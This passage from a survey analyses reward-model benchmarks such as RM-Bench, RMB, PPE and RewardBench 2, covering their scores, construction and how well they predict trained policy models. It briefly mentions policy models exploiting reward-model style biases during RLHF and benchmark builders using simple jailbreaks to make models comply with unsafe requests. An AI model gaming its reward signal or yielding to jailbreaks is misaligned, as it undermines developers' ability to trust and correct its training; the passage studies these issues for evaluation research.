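| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 82.6 | 71.6 | 50.7 | 68.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, DPO on HH-RLHF | 53.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 62.1 |
| Tulu 2.5 13B, scalar, on Chatbot Arena data | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 52.2 |

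The best average on RM-Bench was 70.1%, from a model that had scored 92.5 on RewardBench. That restored plenty of headroom, but the top three models are effectively tied. The standard error of the average is between 0.4 and 1.3 points, depending on how often the nine comparisons on a prompt succeed or fail together.

Content differences that are harder to judge probably explain most of the Skywork model's 22-point drop from RewardBench, although the two tests differ in other ways. The model scored only 74.7% on normal comparisons, where both answers have the same style, so most of the drop has little to do with the conflict between style and substance. Its results by domain also make its score on hard comparisons look less like random guessing.

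| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 80.0 | 33.9 |
| Mathematics | 87.6 | 65.9 | 28.4 |
| Code | 75.9 | 56.9 | 30.7 |
| Safety | 97.7 | 96.1 | 93.4 |

The 46.6% combines 93% in safety with an average of 31% in the other domains. In chat, the model usually scored the correct answer higher when the styles matched, but a more elaborate style in the wrong answer outweighed the error. In code, it scored only 56.9% on normal comparisons, so it could hardly distinguish a working program from a broken one, and removing its bias toward long answers would not fix that weakness.

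Style bias also varies by subject within one model. In mathematics, InternLM2-20B-Reward scored 64.9% on easy, 68.2% on normal and 67.4% on hard comparisons, so style hardly affected it there. Its score also held steady when Wu and colleagues swapped the answer formats in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. In chat, however, its score fell from 92.4% on easy comparisons to 23.7% on hard ones.

Nemotron-4-340B-Reward had the highest hard accuracy among the top ten. It rates correctness and verbosity separately, which should help a reward model distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues plotted both ratings and found that the correctness rating clearly separated right answers from wrong ones only in safety. In code and mathematics, right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

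Liu and colleagues also compared the implicit rewards of DPO models with scalar reward models trained on the same data. On each of four preference datasets, the DPO model scored 2.0 to 5.3 points higher. When the researchers stopped dividing by the starting model's probabilities, the DPO models' scores fell by 6 to 14 points and the advantage vanished. One likely reason is that a longer text almost always has a lower total probability, and the division largely cancels this effect. The best of these DPO models averaged only 62.1%, so the comparison does not show that DPO would improve on the leading reward models.

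### Reading the hard score

The model with the highest hard accuracy in the test, 69.6%, ranked 21st on average. Its easy accuracy was 53.6%, which means it leaned towards short, plain answers. Style preferences lower most models' accuracy on hard comparisons, but this one raised it, so neither score is a good measure of the model's ability to find errors.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, produced a similar trade-off on purpose. They trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on the cleaned Skywork pairs and estimated how each training pair affected its losses on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons. They then reweighted the pairs to raise hard accuracy while lowering easy accuracy, and retrained the model. Averaged over five runs, hard accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, easy accuracy fell from 87.6% to 73.6%, and the overall score barely changed (66.9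 to 66.4).

Some of the loss on easy comparisons is harmless, because the same bias had inflated the earlier score. In chat, the retrained model scored about 66% on both easy and hard comparisons, compared with 90.5% and 29.9% before retraining. That is an improvement for RLHF, since a policy model would exploit the bias. But normal accuracy in chat rose by only about a point, so the model was hardly better at spotting false statements.

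The change also lowered easy accuracy by 44 points on harmless prompts that sound alarming. The correct response to these prompts is usually a full answer and the wrong one a short refusal, so a model that has learned to penalise length will favour the refusal. When Wang and colleagues set separate targets for each subject, hard accuracy rose by 10.2 points, the overall score rose by 1.7, and most of this loss disappeared. A gain on hard comparisons is therefore most convincing when normal accuracy also rises, or at least holds steady, in every domain.

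### The link with trained policy models

The abstract of *RM-Bench* describes a strong correlation between scores on the benchmark and the performance of policy models, but the evidence comes from only four pairs of models. Liu and colleagues compared the RM-Bench scores of four 13-billion-parameter reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series with the mathematics, code and safety results of the policy models trained with them using PPO, a standard method for RLHF. Each reward model was trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset.

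The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench (p = 0.07) and 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). Both p-values are consistent with twelve data points, one for each of the four models in each of the three areas. Even if all twelve were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.04 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap too much to establish which benchmark predicts better. The body of the paper describes the correlation as moderate, a more cautious claim than the abstract's.

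The choice of scores also raises a problem, because Liu and colleagues used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code. They reasoned that models write code in a fairly uniform style.

| Reward model's training data | Mathematics, hard | Mathematics, normal | Code, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 36.0 | 56.3 | 50.7 |
| StackExchange | 15.9 | 51.2 | 53.7 |
| Nectar | 63.6 | 47.8 | 49.1 |
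| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 13.9 | 50.9 | 50.6 |

In code, all four models were close to guessing, and the differences between them were about as large as chance would produce. In mathematics, the model trained on Nectar had by far the best hard accuracy, but only because it preferred shorter solutions. When the styles matched, it did no better than guessing. The correlation in these two areas is therefore very unlikely to reflect the ability to recognise correct answers, which only the HH-RLHF model showed clearly, and only in mathematics.

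The evidence on style itself is more plausible, since RLHF passes on the reward model's preferences to the policy model. Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat test, can report results with and without an adjustment for length and Markdown. Policy models' scores fell less under this adjustment when their reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat. But there were again only four reward models, three with hard accuracies between 13% and 20% and one at 53%, so that one largely determines the trend.

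Liu and colleagues also report that reward models with higher RM-Bench scores did better in best-of-N sampling on HumanEval and MATH. RM-Bench takes its mathematics prompts from MATH and its code prompts from HumanEvalPack, an extension of HumanEval, so the two sets of scores are not independent. The main study has the same weakness, because its tests for policy models include XSTest and an extended HumanEval. Malik and colleagues warn that such overlap can distort a claimed correlation.

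The paper lists as a limitation that the link may not hold for other base models or training methods, and later work gives reason for caution about reward model benchmarks in general. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes the correlation between existing benchmarks and the performance of trained policy models as weak. In *R-Align* (2026), two generative judges had similar scores on RewardBench 2 and two other tests, but the policy model trained with one of them collapsed during RLHF. That experiment did not include RM-Bench.

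### Old prompts and public data

In *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, Zhilin Wang recommended RM-Bench as the best general test then available. He valued the manual checks and the use of one model to write both answers, and the only drawback he listed was its restriction to English. Liu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, so a reward model built on GPT-4o might favour them. They also note that the three styles leave out other biases, such as one reward model's strong preference for code without any explanation.

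The room for improvement shrank fairly soon. The research group THU-KEG later added results to the *RM-Bench* project page for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that served as a generative judge. It scored 85.3% overall and 80.2% on hard comparisons, and later models passed 90% overall. In mathematics it scored 93.0% on hard comparisons, almost the same as its average in that subject, since a judge that can solve the problem has little need to rely on style. Its code scores varied just as little with difficulty but were lower, at about 73%, so its mistakes there had little to do with style.

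Later chat scores are not exactly comparable with the launch scores. The RM-Bench paper gives the number of chat prompts as 183 in one place and 129 in another. The chat percentages published at launch are possible only with 183 prompts, while those for DeepSeek-R1 are possible only with 129. Later papers appear to use the smaller set, since *RM-R1* (2025) lists 129 chat prompts and *AdaJudge* (2026) gives a total of about 1,330 items.

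Like RewardBench, RM-Bench compares two answers at a time. Its data files are public, so a developer can tune a reward model to them. Wang and colleagues did so openly, using losses on RM-Bench to reweight their training data, and relied on RewardBench 2 as a separate check.

The prompts were not new either. Liu and colleagues took some safety prompts directly from RewardBench. They also started from 984 code prompts and 447 mathematics prompts, exactly the numbers of code and mathematics pairs in RewardBench, so the two benchmarks very probably share much of their material. Since Skywork's training data overlapped with RewardBench's mathematics prompts, a reward model trained on that data could already have seen some of RM-Bench's questions, although GPT-4o's answers to them were new. Malik and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks lists RM-Bench as having neither unseen prompts nor prompts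 from real users.

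## October 2024: RMB and PPE, built from real users' questions

RM-Bench reused many of RewardBench's prompts, and its evidence about trained policy models came from only four reward models. Two benchmarks from the same month were built from questions real users had asked chatbots, and both papers also checked whether high-scoring reward models led to better answers. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covered a wide range of requests and had reward models pick the best of several answers. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. PPE combines human votes with answers that a program can check. They then trained policy models with nine of the reward models they had scored.

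### How Zhou and colleagues built RMB

RMB sorts requests into 49 scenarios. Of these, 37 test helpfulness and fall under 12 broader tasks, such as code, translation, summarisation and role play. The other 12 test harmlessness and include violent crime, privacy and self-harm. RMB has so many categories because a good answer looks different in each. Brevity suits a summary but not always a story. A request for help with a violent crime calls for a firm refusal, while someone who mentions self-harm also needs support.

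Most prompts come from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues kept short conversations in English (translation requests excepted) and removed near-duplicates. They also discarded easy prompts, meaning helpfulness prompts that Vicuna 7B, a weak early chat model, could answer well and harmful prompts that an early Mistral 7B model responded to safely. That left 2,134 helpfulness prompts and 1,021 harmlessness prompts.

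Fourteen language models wrote the answers, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters. For each prompt, GPT-4 then listed up to five features that a good answer should have. It scored each answer from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, based on how many of these features it found, so an answer with three of them got a 3.

Two answers to the same prompt could form a preference pair if their scores differed, but by less than 2.5 points. This filter removed the most obvious pairs, but it also raised the share of pairs whose label depends on a difference of half a point or one point, where GPT-4's judgment is least certain. The final set has 10,067 helpfulness pairs and 7,064 harmlessness pairs.

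In RewardBench's harmlessness pairs, one answer usually refuses and the other complies. RMB also includes pairs in which both answers are harmless, and in those it ranks an answer that offers useful guidance above a bare refusal.

### From pairs to lists

RMB also has a best-of-N test, with 2,109 lists for helpfulness and 1,677 for harmlessness. Each list contains one winner and at least two losers, all answers to the same prompt. For M lists, where list i has Pᵢ losers, the score is

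$$\text{Best-of-N accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\prod_{j=1}^{P_i} g(\text{winner}_i, \text{loser}_{ij})$$

g is 1 if the reward model prefers the winner and 0 if it does not, so a single failure makes the product 0. Suppose a model wins 80% of individual comparisons and a list has three losers. If the comparisons are independent, the model passes about 51% of such lists (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

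The real pass rate is usually higher, because a winner scored too low tends to lose to several answers in the same list.

Zhou and colleagues report that scores fell by 17.5% on average from pairs to lists. This figure is in percentage points, since the leaderboard's scores differ by about 18 points on average. Scores fell more for generative judges than for scalar models, by 19 points versus 17 in helpfulness and 22 versus 16 in harmlessness.

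Part of that difference probably comes from the format. A scalar model that scores answers at random still ranks the winner first in a quarter of lists with three losers. A generative judge in RMB compares the winner with each loser separately, so a judge that guesses gets all three comparisons right in only one list in eight. The lists are therefore a harder test for judges, even when the two kinds of model are equally good at single comparisons.

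Scores on lists also vary more across models. In helpfulness their standard deviation is 12 points, against 8 for pairs, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that lists distinguish models better. But there are almost five times as many pairs as lists, so each pairwise score has a smaller standard error, which offsets some or all of the advantage. The two formats ranked the models almost identically in helpfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but less similarly in harmlessness, where the correlation was 0.65.

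### The RMB leaderboard

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, and the table shows eleven of them. The overall score is the average of the four columns before it.

| Rank | Model | Helpfulness, lists | Helpfulness, pairs | Harmlessness, lists | Harmlessness, pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o (judge) | 63.9 | 81.5 | 68.2 | 81.4 | 73.8 |
| 2 | Qwen2-72B-Instruct (judge) | 64.5 | 81.0 | 64.9 | 78.9 | 72.3 |
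| 3 | Starling-RM-34B | 60.4 | 77.4 | 67.4 | 79.5 | 71.2 |
| 4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 70.5 | 83.8 | 51.8 | 76.4 | 70.6 |
| 5 | Mistral Large (judge) | 67.8 | 81.7 | 58.3 | 72.5 | 70.1 |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.7 | 78.1 | 60.3 | 75.9 | 69.3 |
| 8 | Eurus-RM-7B | 67.9 | 81.8 | 54.3 | 69.3 | 68.3 |
| 11 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 63.6 | 78.7 | 49.7 | 66.3 | 64.6 |
| 14 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 47.2 | 65.3 | 56.1 | 72.1 | 60.2 |
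| 16 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (judge) | 53.6 | 76.3 | 29.9 | 66.1 | 56.5 |
| 19 | Llama 2 70B Chat (judge) | 28.9 | 61.3 | 24.9 | 60.2 | 43.8 |

The ranking differs sharply from RewardBench's. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which ranked first on RewardBench in September 2024 with 93.8, came 14th of 19. Starling-RM-34B, which led RewardBench in March with 82.7, was the best scalar model.

Much of the change in rankings comes from harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first in helpfulness but passed only about half of the harmlessness lists. According to Zhou and colleagues, some judges give neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their safety training, and a judge that declines to choose fails the item. That explanation doesn't apply to scalar models, but their results also varied across harmlessness scenarios. In scenarios about sex, some models scored above 70% while others did worse than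 guessing, and every model was weak on privacy and intellectual property.

Across all 19 models, the list scores for helpfulness and harmlessness have a rank correlation of about +0.55, so models that were better at one tended to be better at the other. Among the top ten, Zhou and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.57, which they take as a sign that a reward model can hardly be good at both. The conflict is plausible, since a refusal is harmless and usually unhelpful. But the negative correlation is partly a result of selecting the top ten by combined score, because a model that is mediocre at one goal has to be strong at the other to qualify.

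The two Skywork critics, which are generative judges, had the same harmlessness score on lists as on pairs (61.4 for the larger one and 57.8 for the smaller), while every other model scored at least 12 points lower on lists. Zhou and colleagues suggest that critics may be especially good at lists, but a copying error seems more likely because both critics' scores match to three digits.

### Human agreement and the attainable score

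GPT-4's labels are only useful if people would mostly choose the same answer. Zhou and colleagues had three students judge a sample of 200 pairs, and the labels matched their judgments 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. Either figure could be off by several points because the sample was so small.

These percentages are not upper limits for a reward model, because the students also disagreed with each other. Any two of them agreed on 70% of helpfulness pairs. If the level of disagreement were the same on every pair, the students would split about 82 to 18 on each one. GPT-4's labels would then need to match the majority on about 90% of pairs to match a random student 75.4% of the time. A reward model that always followed the majority would therefore score about 90%.

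In a second check, on separate helpfulness pairs where all three students agreed, GPT-4's scores matched their choice slightly less often, 84.7% of the time. The highest attainable pairwise score for helpfulness is therefore probably between 85% and 90%, unless a model also reproduces GPT-4's preferences and mistakes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet already scored 83.8% when the benchmark launched, so the pairs left the best models little room to improve.

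The lists left more room for improvement, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 70.5% of them. But wrong labels affect lists more than pairs, because one mislabelled loser is enough to fail a model that ranks every answer correctly. If 10% of comparisons were mislabelled independently, such a model would pass 81% of lists with two losers and 73% of lists with three. The true limits are probably higher, because comparisons in a list share a winner, so their errors tend to occur together.

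Estimates of GPT-4's accuracy as a labeller conflict in harmlessness. The students agreed with each other on 86% of pairs, and by the same calculation GPT-4 agreed with the majority only 83% of the time. On the pairs where the students were unanimous, however, its labels were right 97.6% of the time. The 97.6% may be too high, since Zhou and colleagues used a human-labelled set to refine their scoring method. When Claude 3 Opus did the scoring instead, agreement fell to 87.1%, so the two judges must have disagreed on at least a tenth of these pairs. Using GPT-4 as the labeller could therefore have helped GPT-4o, which comes from the same company, rank first in harmlessness. In helpfulness the two judges matched the students almost equally well, and GPT-4o did not rank first.

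The students also agreed with only 74.8% of RewardBench's helpfulness labels and 72.4% of those in Chat Hard. By then the best reward models matched about 90% of the Chat Hard labels. The students may have overlooked subtle errors that RewardBench's builders had checked for, or the reward models may have learned preferences the students did not share.

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce the effect of doubtful labels. They had two large language models each vote ten times on every pair, and gave less weight to pairs with divided votes. The students agreed with each other more often on pairs with clearer votes. But the weighting did not improve the benchmark's ability to predict results, possibly because it favoured pairs that were already easy for large models.

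### RMB and best-of-five sampling

Zhou and colleagues tested whether RMB scores predict how well reward models work in practice. They had scalar reward models pick the best of five answers to prompts from other tests. In some runs one language model wrote all five answers, and in others five different models wrote one each. They measured the quality of the picks with MixEval-Hard and Arena-Hard, which test helpfulness, and AdvBench, which tests responses to harmful requests. They then compared the resulting rankings of the reward models with their rankings on RMB and RewardBench.

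RMB's rankings correlated positively with the results, and its lists generally predicted them better than its pairs did. RewardBench's rankings correlated poorly. This supports the complaint that RewardBench scores no longer reflected performance in use, but the evidence is weak. The leaderboard includes only eight scalar models, and with eight models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Picking the best of five is also nearly the same task as RMB's lists, so the lists should predict it well.

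Best-of-five sampling also optimizes less strongly against a reward model than RLHF does. Zhou and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning, which they considered too slow and unstable.

### Votes and checkable answers in PPE

PPE uses no labels from language models. Its first part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous chat models and vote for the better answer. The answers come from 20 popular models, and the questions are in more than 121 languages, with 55% in English. Frick and colleagues chose mostly models that had already been through RLHF because they expected the answers to be harder to tell apart.

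The second part tests correctness, using 2,555 prompts from five existing tests with answers that a program can check: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (science), MBPP-Plus (code) and IFEval (following instructions). For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 answers (81,760 in total), so the right and wrong answers to a prompt always come from the same model. The wrong answers are mistakes the models actually made, as in RM-Bench's mathematics and code. Frick and colleagues dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right.

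Having 32 answers per prompt makes it possible to see what happens as a reward model gets more to choose from. For a random set S of K answers, let g(s) be 1 if answer s is correct and 0 otherwise, and let r(s) be its reward. The expected share of correct picks is

$$\text{score}(K) = \mathbb{E}_{S}\left[\,g\left(\arg\max_{s \in S} r(s)\right)\right]$$

A perfect reward model would pick better answers as K grows, because a larger set is more likely to contain a correct one. But a larger set is also more likely to contain a wrong answer that an imperfect model scores too highly. When InternLM2-7B-Reward chose among answers by Claude 3 Haiku, its picks were right 56.5% of the time at the best value of K, averaged over the five tests, but only 46.2% of the time with all 32 answers. Athene-RM-70B, the strongest reward model on PPE, fell from 63.3% to 60.5%.

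PPE also has a pairwise version of the correctness test, so that generative judges can be tested too. Athene-RM-70B scored 69%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 68% with the better of two prompts. Code was again a weak point. On MBPP-Plus, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward scored 49% and InternLM2-7B-Reward 44%, both worse than guessing. Always picking the longer answer scored only 31%, so the correct programs tended to be shorter, and a preference for length may have misled these models.

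The same rule scored 59.8% on the votes, higher than three well-known reward models: Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (59.3%), Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B (59.1%) and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (56.6%). The best scalar model reached 66.6%, and a combination of several judges reached 68.6%.

Most of the 30 points between these scores and 100% are probably unattainable, because each label is a single user's vote. Much stronger language models have hardly improved on the 2024 scores. When *R-Align* tested leading models from 2025 as judges on PPE's votes, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 69.8%. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 62.7%.

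### Nine reward models put to use

Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models, chosen for their popularity and high RewardBench scores, to train nine versions of the same policy model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Most benchmark builders avoid this step because of the cost.

The base model wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored all of them, and the highest-scoring one became the chosen answer. The rejected answer came from a randomly drawn position in that reward model's ranking, with the same draw used for all nine reward models. Frick and colleagues trained the policy models on these pairs with DPO, then put the trained models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with three unaltered Llama models. Users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

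| Reward model | Arena score of the policy model | 95% interval | Accuracy on PPE's votes | Accuracy on PPE's checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.6 | 69 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.6 | 62 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.1 | 60 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.1 | 64 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.6 | 61 |
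| None (base model) | 1178 | 1168–1187 | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.4 | 61 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.6 | 56 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.0 | 63 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.3 | 61 |

Arena scores work like chess ratings, so the 38-point gap between the best policy model and the base model means that users would prefer the best model in about 55% of votes, excluding ties. Training with four of the nine reward models brought no improvement, but the resulting models' confidence intervals overlap widely with the base model's, so the data don't show harm either. Adjusting for length and Markdown, as LMArena does to separate style from substance, lowered the top score by seven points and hardly changed the ranking.

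### Which measures predicted the outcome

Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena results. Among the tests with checkable answers, MATH was the best predictor. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena results. It rose to 0.80 when they judged each reward model by roughly its worst category of prompts instead of its average. They suggest that a policy model in training can exploit any weak area of a reward model, which would make the worst category matter most.

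A reward model's scores for the answers of the 20 chat models imply a ranking of those models, which can be compared with the ranking from human votes. How closely the two rankings agreed had almost no correlation with the training results. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the 20 models better than any other scalar model, with a rank correlation of 0.95, but had the lowest accuracy on individual votes. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* concludes that accuracy is suitable for choosing a reward model for training, and ranking agreement for choosing a judge to compare finished models.

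The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it is based on only nine models, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared over 70 combinations of measure and prompt category with the same nine outcomes, and with that many comparisons, a few would correlate well by chance.

The correlation between accuracy on the votes and the Arena result, calculated from the scores in the table, is 0.71, but it drops to 0.28 without the two Athene models. The evidence for PPE therefore depends heavily on one family of models. Frick, Li, Jiao and Zhu, who co-wrote PPE, had also worked on Athene, though this cannot have influenced the outcome because the users voted blind. Among the other models, PPE sometimes missed a large difference. The two InternLM2 models scored similarly on both parts of PPE, but their policy models finished 31 points apart.

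PPE also had an advantage over other benchmarks because its votes came from Chatbot Arena, as did 7,000 of the 8,000 training prompts and the votes used to judge the trained models. A test drawn from the same users and kinds of question should predict those users' votes better than one built from other material. It is unclear whether PPE would also predict results on, say, safety or long programming tasks.

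Frick and colleagues acknowledge the other limits. They trained one base model with one method, DPO, which learned from a fixed set of answers. In PPO, the policy model keeps writing new answers, so it has more opportunity to find flaws in the reward model. The match between the two models may also matter, since Malik and colleagues later found that RLHF results depend on whether the reward model and the policy model come from the same lineage.

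Later descriptions tend to drop these reservations. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, calls PPE a reliable benchmark for real-world use because it correlates strongly with RLHF performance. The *R-Align* experiment gives reason to doubt this. One policy model improved and the other collapsed, although the judges used to train them had scored 65.2% and 65.1% on PPE's votes. When the collapsed model's judge picked the right answer, its explanation missed the real reason 62% of the time, compared with 37% for the other judge.

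### The negative correlation with RewardBench

Among the nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse policy models. ArmoRM, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had each led the RewardBench leaderboard at some point in 2024, but their policy models ranked fifth, last and joint seventh among the nine.

Nine models are too few to show that a high RewardBench score is a bad sign, since a correlation would have to be stronger than about −0.67 to be significant. Frick and colleagues also picked models that already did well on RewardBench, so the differences between their scores were small, and some were within sampling error. This makes any relationship harder to detect. The experiment provides little evidence about the gap between a reward model at 70% and one at 90%. It does show that RewardBench did not help in choosing among the top models, which was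 what developers were using it for.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B is the most striking case, but it may not have been running properly when it did badly on RMB, on PPE and in training. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the same pairs, clearly beat it on both benchmarks. In the reWordBench experiments, version 0.2 of the larger model also fell well short of its published results. The larger model's PPE results are consistent with a fault. It ordered 20 chat models almost perfectly but barely beat guessing on single votes, which is how a good reward model would behave if random noise were added to its scores. The noise would average out over thousands of answers but spoil individual comparisons. A software or precision fault could cause that, although nobody has shown that one did.

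Skywork's smaller model gives a fairer comparison. It scored 92.5 on RewardBench, almost ten points more than Starling-RM-34B. On PPE's votes the two nearly tied, at 62.4% and 62.9%. On RMB, the Skywork model led by about two points on helpfulness lists and by less than one on helpfulness pairs. It trailed by seven points on harmlessness lists and four on harmlessness pairs.

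## June 2025: how RewardBench 2 was built and scored

In June 2025, fifteen months after the first RewardBench, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released its replacement, RewardBench 2. Ai2 (2025) wrote that it had taken a long time to learn from the first version. It wanted a much harder test whose scores would track results in RLHF and best-of-N sampling more closely. Nathan Lambert, who worked on both versions, said in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* that the main changes were unseen human prompts, a harder scoring setup and new domains.

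RewardBench 2 uses new prompts in response to contamination. It gives the reward model four answers to rank instead of two, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Its new domains cover skills that the first version did not test separately, such as spotting false statements. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on average than on RewardBench. ICLR 2026 lists their paper under the name *RewardEval*.

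### Where the prompts came from

Most of the prompts come from WildChat, whose public conversations also supplied RMB. Malik and colleagues used conversations that the WildChat project had not released. They rated the prompts with QuRater, a model that scores the quality of texts, sorted them by topic with a classifier, and inspected them by hand. Together with the prompts from other sources, this gave them about 3,000 candidates, which further manual checks cut to 1,865. (The paper's text says 1,876, but the counts for the six domains add up to 1,865.)

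RewardBench 2's builders also compared its prompts with twenty widely used tests of finished language models and made sure that none overlapped. RM-Bench lacked this separation because its builders took its mathematics problems from MATH, which they also used to test the reward models' picks.

The overlap check did not cover the data developers use to train reward models. RewardBench 2 relies on the conversations having been private to guard against that kind of contamination, and this protection weakened when Ai2 published the dataset.

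About 70% of the benchmark's prompts, 1,313 of 1,865, are unseen prompts from the unreleased conversations. Malik and colleagues added their own instruction to 160 of these, so 62% of the benchmark consists of unseen prompts exactly as users wrote them. The 450 safety prompts come from CoCoNot, a public 2024 dataset of requests that a chatbot should not simply fulfil. The remaining 102 prompts are also new, but Malik and colleagues wrote them with some help from AI models.

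### The six domains

| Domain | Items | Prompts | Source of wrong answers | Check on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Unreleased WildChat | Natural errors and errors made on request | Two AI judges |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Unreleased WildChat plus a constraint | Answers that break the constraint | A program |
| Math | 183 | Unreleased WildChat | Failed attempts | Majority vote, then a person |
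| Safety | 450 | CoCoNot | Answers that comply | GPT-4o with rubrics |
| Focus | 495 | Unreleased WildChat | Answers to an altered prompt | The method only, not each item |
| Ties | 102 | Written by the authors | Written for the item with AI help | A person |

**Factuality** tests whether a reward model can detect false statements. If a user asks when the Berlin Wall fell, one answer might give 1989 and the other three might each contain an error. Malik and colleagues collected ordinary answers from nine language models, along with answers from models told to include subtle mistakes. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate. They then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to choose the most accurate of the four answers in each item and discarded the item if its choice didn't match GPT-4o's labels, which removed around 30% of the items.

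The second judge cannot catch a mistake that both judges make. Suppose GPT-4o's labels were right for 80% of the items before the check. If Claude accepted one in ten of the wrong labels, about 3% of the surviving items would be mislabelled. If it accepted half of them, 14% would be. The filter also removes questions on which strong models disagree, and some of those were probably the hardest. It may also favour models from the two companies that made the judges. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 had the highest Factuality scores among the leading models at launch, though this may be because they have more factual knowledge.

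Malik and colleagues also tried building this domain from only one kind of error, and found that natural errors were harder to detect than errors the model was asked to make. A likely reason is that a requested error differs from what the model would normally write, so a reward model built on a similar language model has a fair chance of detecting it. A natural error comes from an ordinary attempt to answer correctly, and a similar reward model may well make the same mistake. RM-Bench's chat items all contain injected errors, so they may be easier to judge than the mistakes that come up in RLHF.

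**Precise instruction following** adds a constraint to a user's question, such as "Answer without the letter u". For a question about sleeping better, for example, only one of the four answers would avoid the letter. The constraints come from the taxonomy of IFEval-OOD, a test of instruction following, and Malik and colleagues confirmed by hand that each one suited its prompt. A short program checks which answers comply, so these labels are probably the most reliable in the benchmark.

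Keeping the answers similar apart from the constraint is difficult. An answer without the letter u can easily sound stilted, and a reward model that scores only fluency would then do worse than guessing. Malik and colleagues took steps to keep the constraint from harming the answer in other ways, and they used only five strong models here because weaker ones rarely satisfy such constraints.

**Math** covers questions from school geometry and physics to university calculus, chemistry and combinatorics. A typical question might be how many ways five people can sit around a round table, where 24 is correct and 120 is a natural mistake. Users' questions come without an answer key, so Malik and colleagues used majority voting, provisionally treating the most common answer among many attempts as correct. They used it to find prompts with one right and three wrong solutions. They then checked every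 item by hand because software often misreads a solution's final answer. Majority voting tends to miss problems that most models get wrong, so the hardest questions are probably underrepresented.

Each **Safety** prompt has one answer that rightly does not comply and three that do. For a question about Bill Gates's personal address, the correct answer declines and the wrong ones give an address, which the models had been told to make up. Twelve models wrote the answers, including Dolphin, which has deliberately weak safeguards. Malik and colleagues used simple jailbreaks in the system prompt to make other models comply. GPT-4o then judged compliance, using a separate rubric for each type of request. Malik and colleagues left out some of CoCoNot's categories, such as subjective questions and requests that treat the chatbot as a person, because people still disagree about the right response.

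As RewardBench 2 describes these items, the correct answer is always the one that does not comply. A reward model that ranked every refusal first would therefore score very well on them, however useless it would be in practice. The first RewardBench guarded against this by including harmless prompts that a model should answer, and RM-Bench has 157 such prompts. Both older benchmarks reveal more about excessive refusal than RewardBench 2 does.

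**Focus** tests whether an answer addresses the user's question, and it replaces RewardBench's Chat Hard section. A language model slightly changes the request in the user's prompt, and answers to the altered prompt serve as the wrong answers. If the user wants a packing list for Norway in winter, the right answer might be a good winter list and the three wrong answers good summer lists. The wrong answers can be as well written as the right one, so a reward model has to compare each answer with the prompt.

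Focus is the largest domain and the only one whose individual labels nobody checked. Malik and colleagues verified the method by hand and considered further filtering unnecessary because altering the prompt makes the answers differ. Their reasoning is mostly convincing, but some altered prompts may differ so little from the originals that an answer to the new prompt still suits the old one.

### Scoring a question with several right answers

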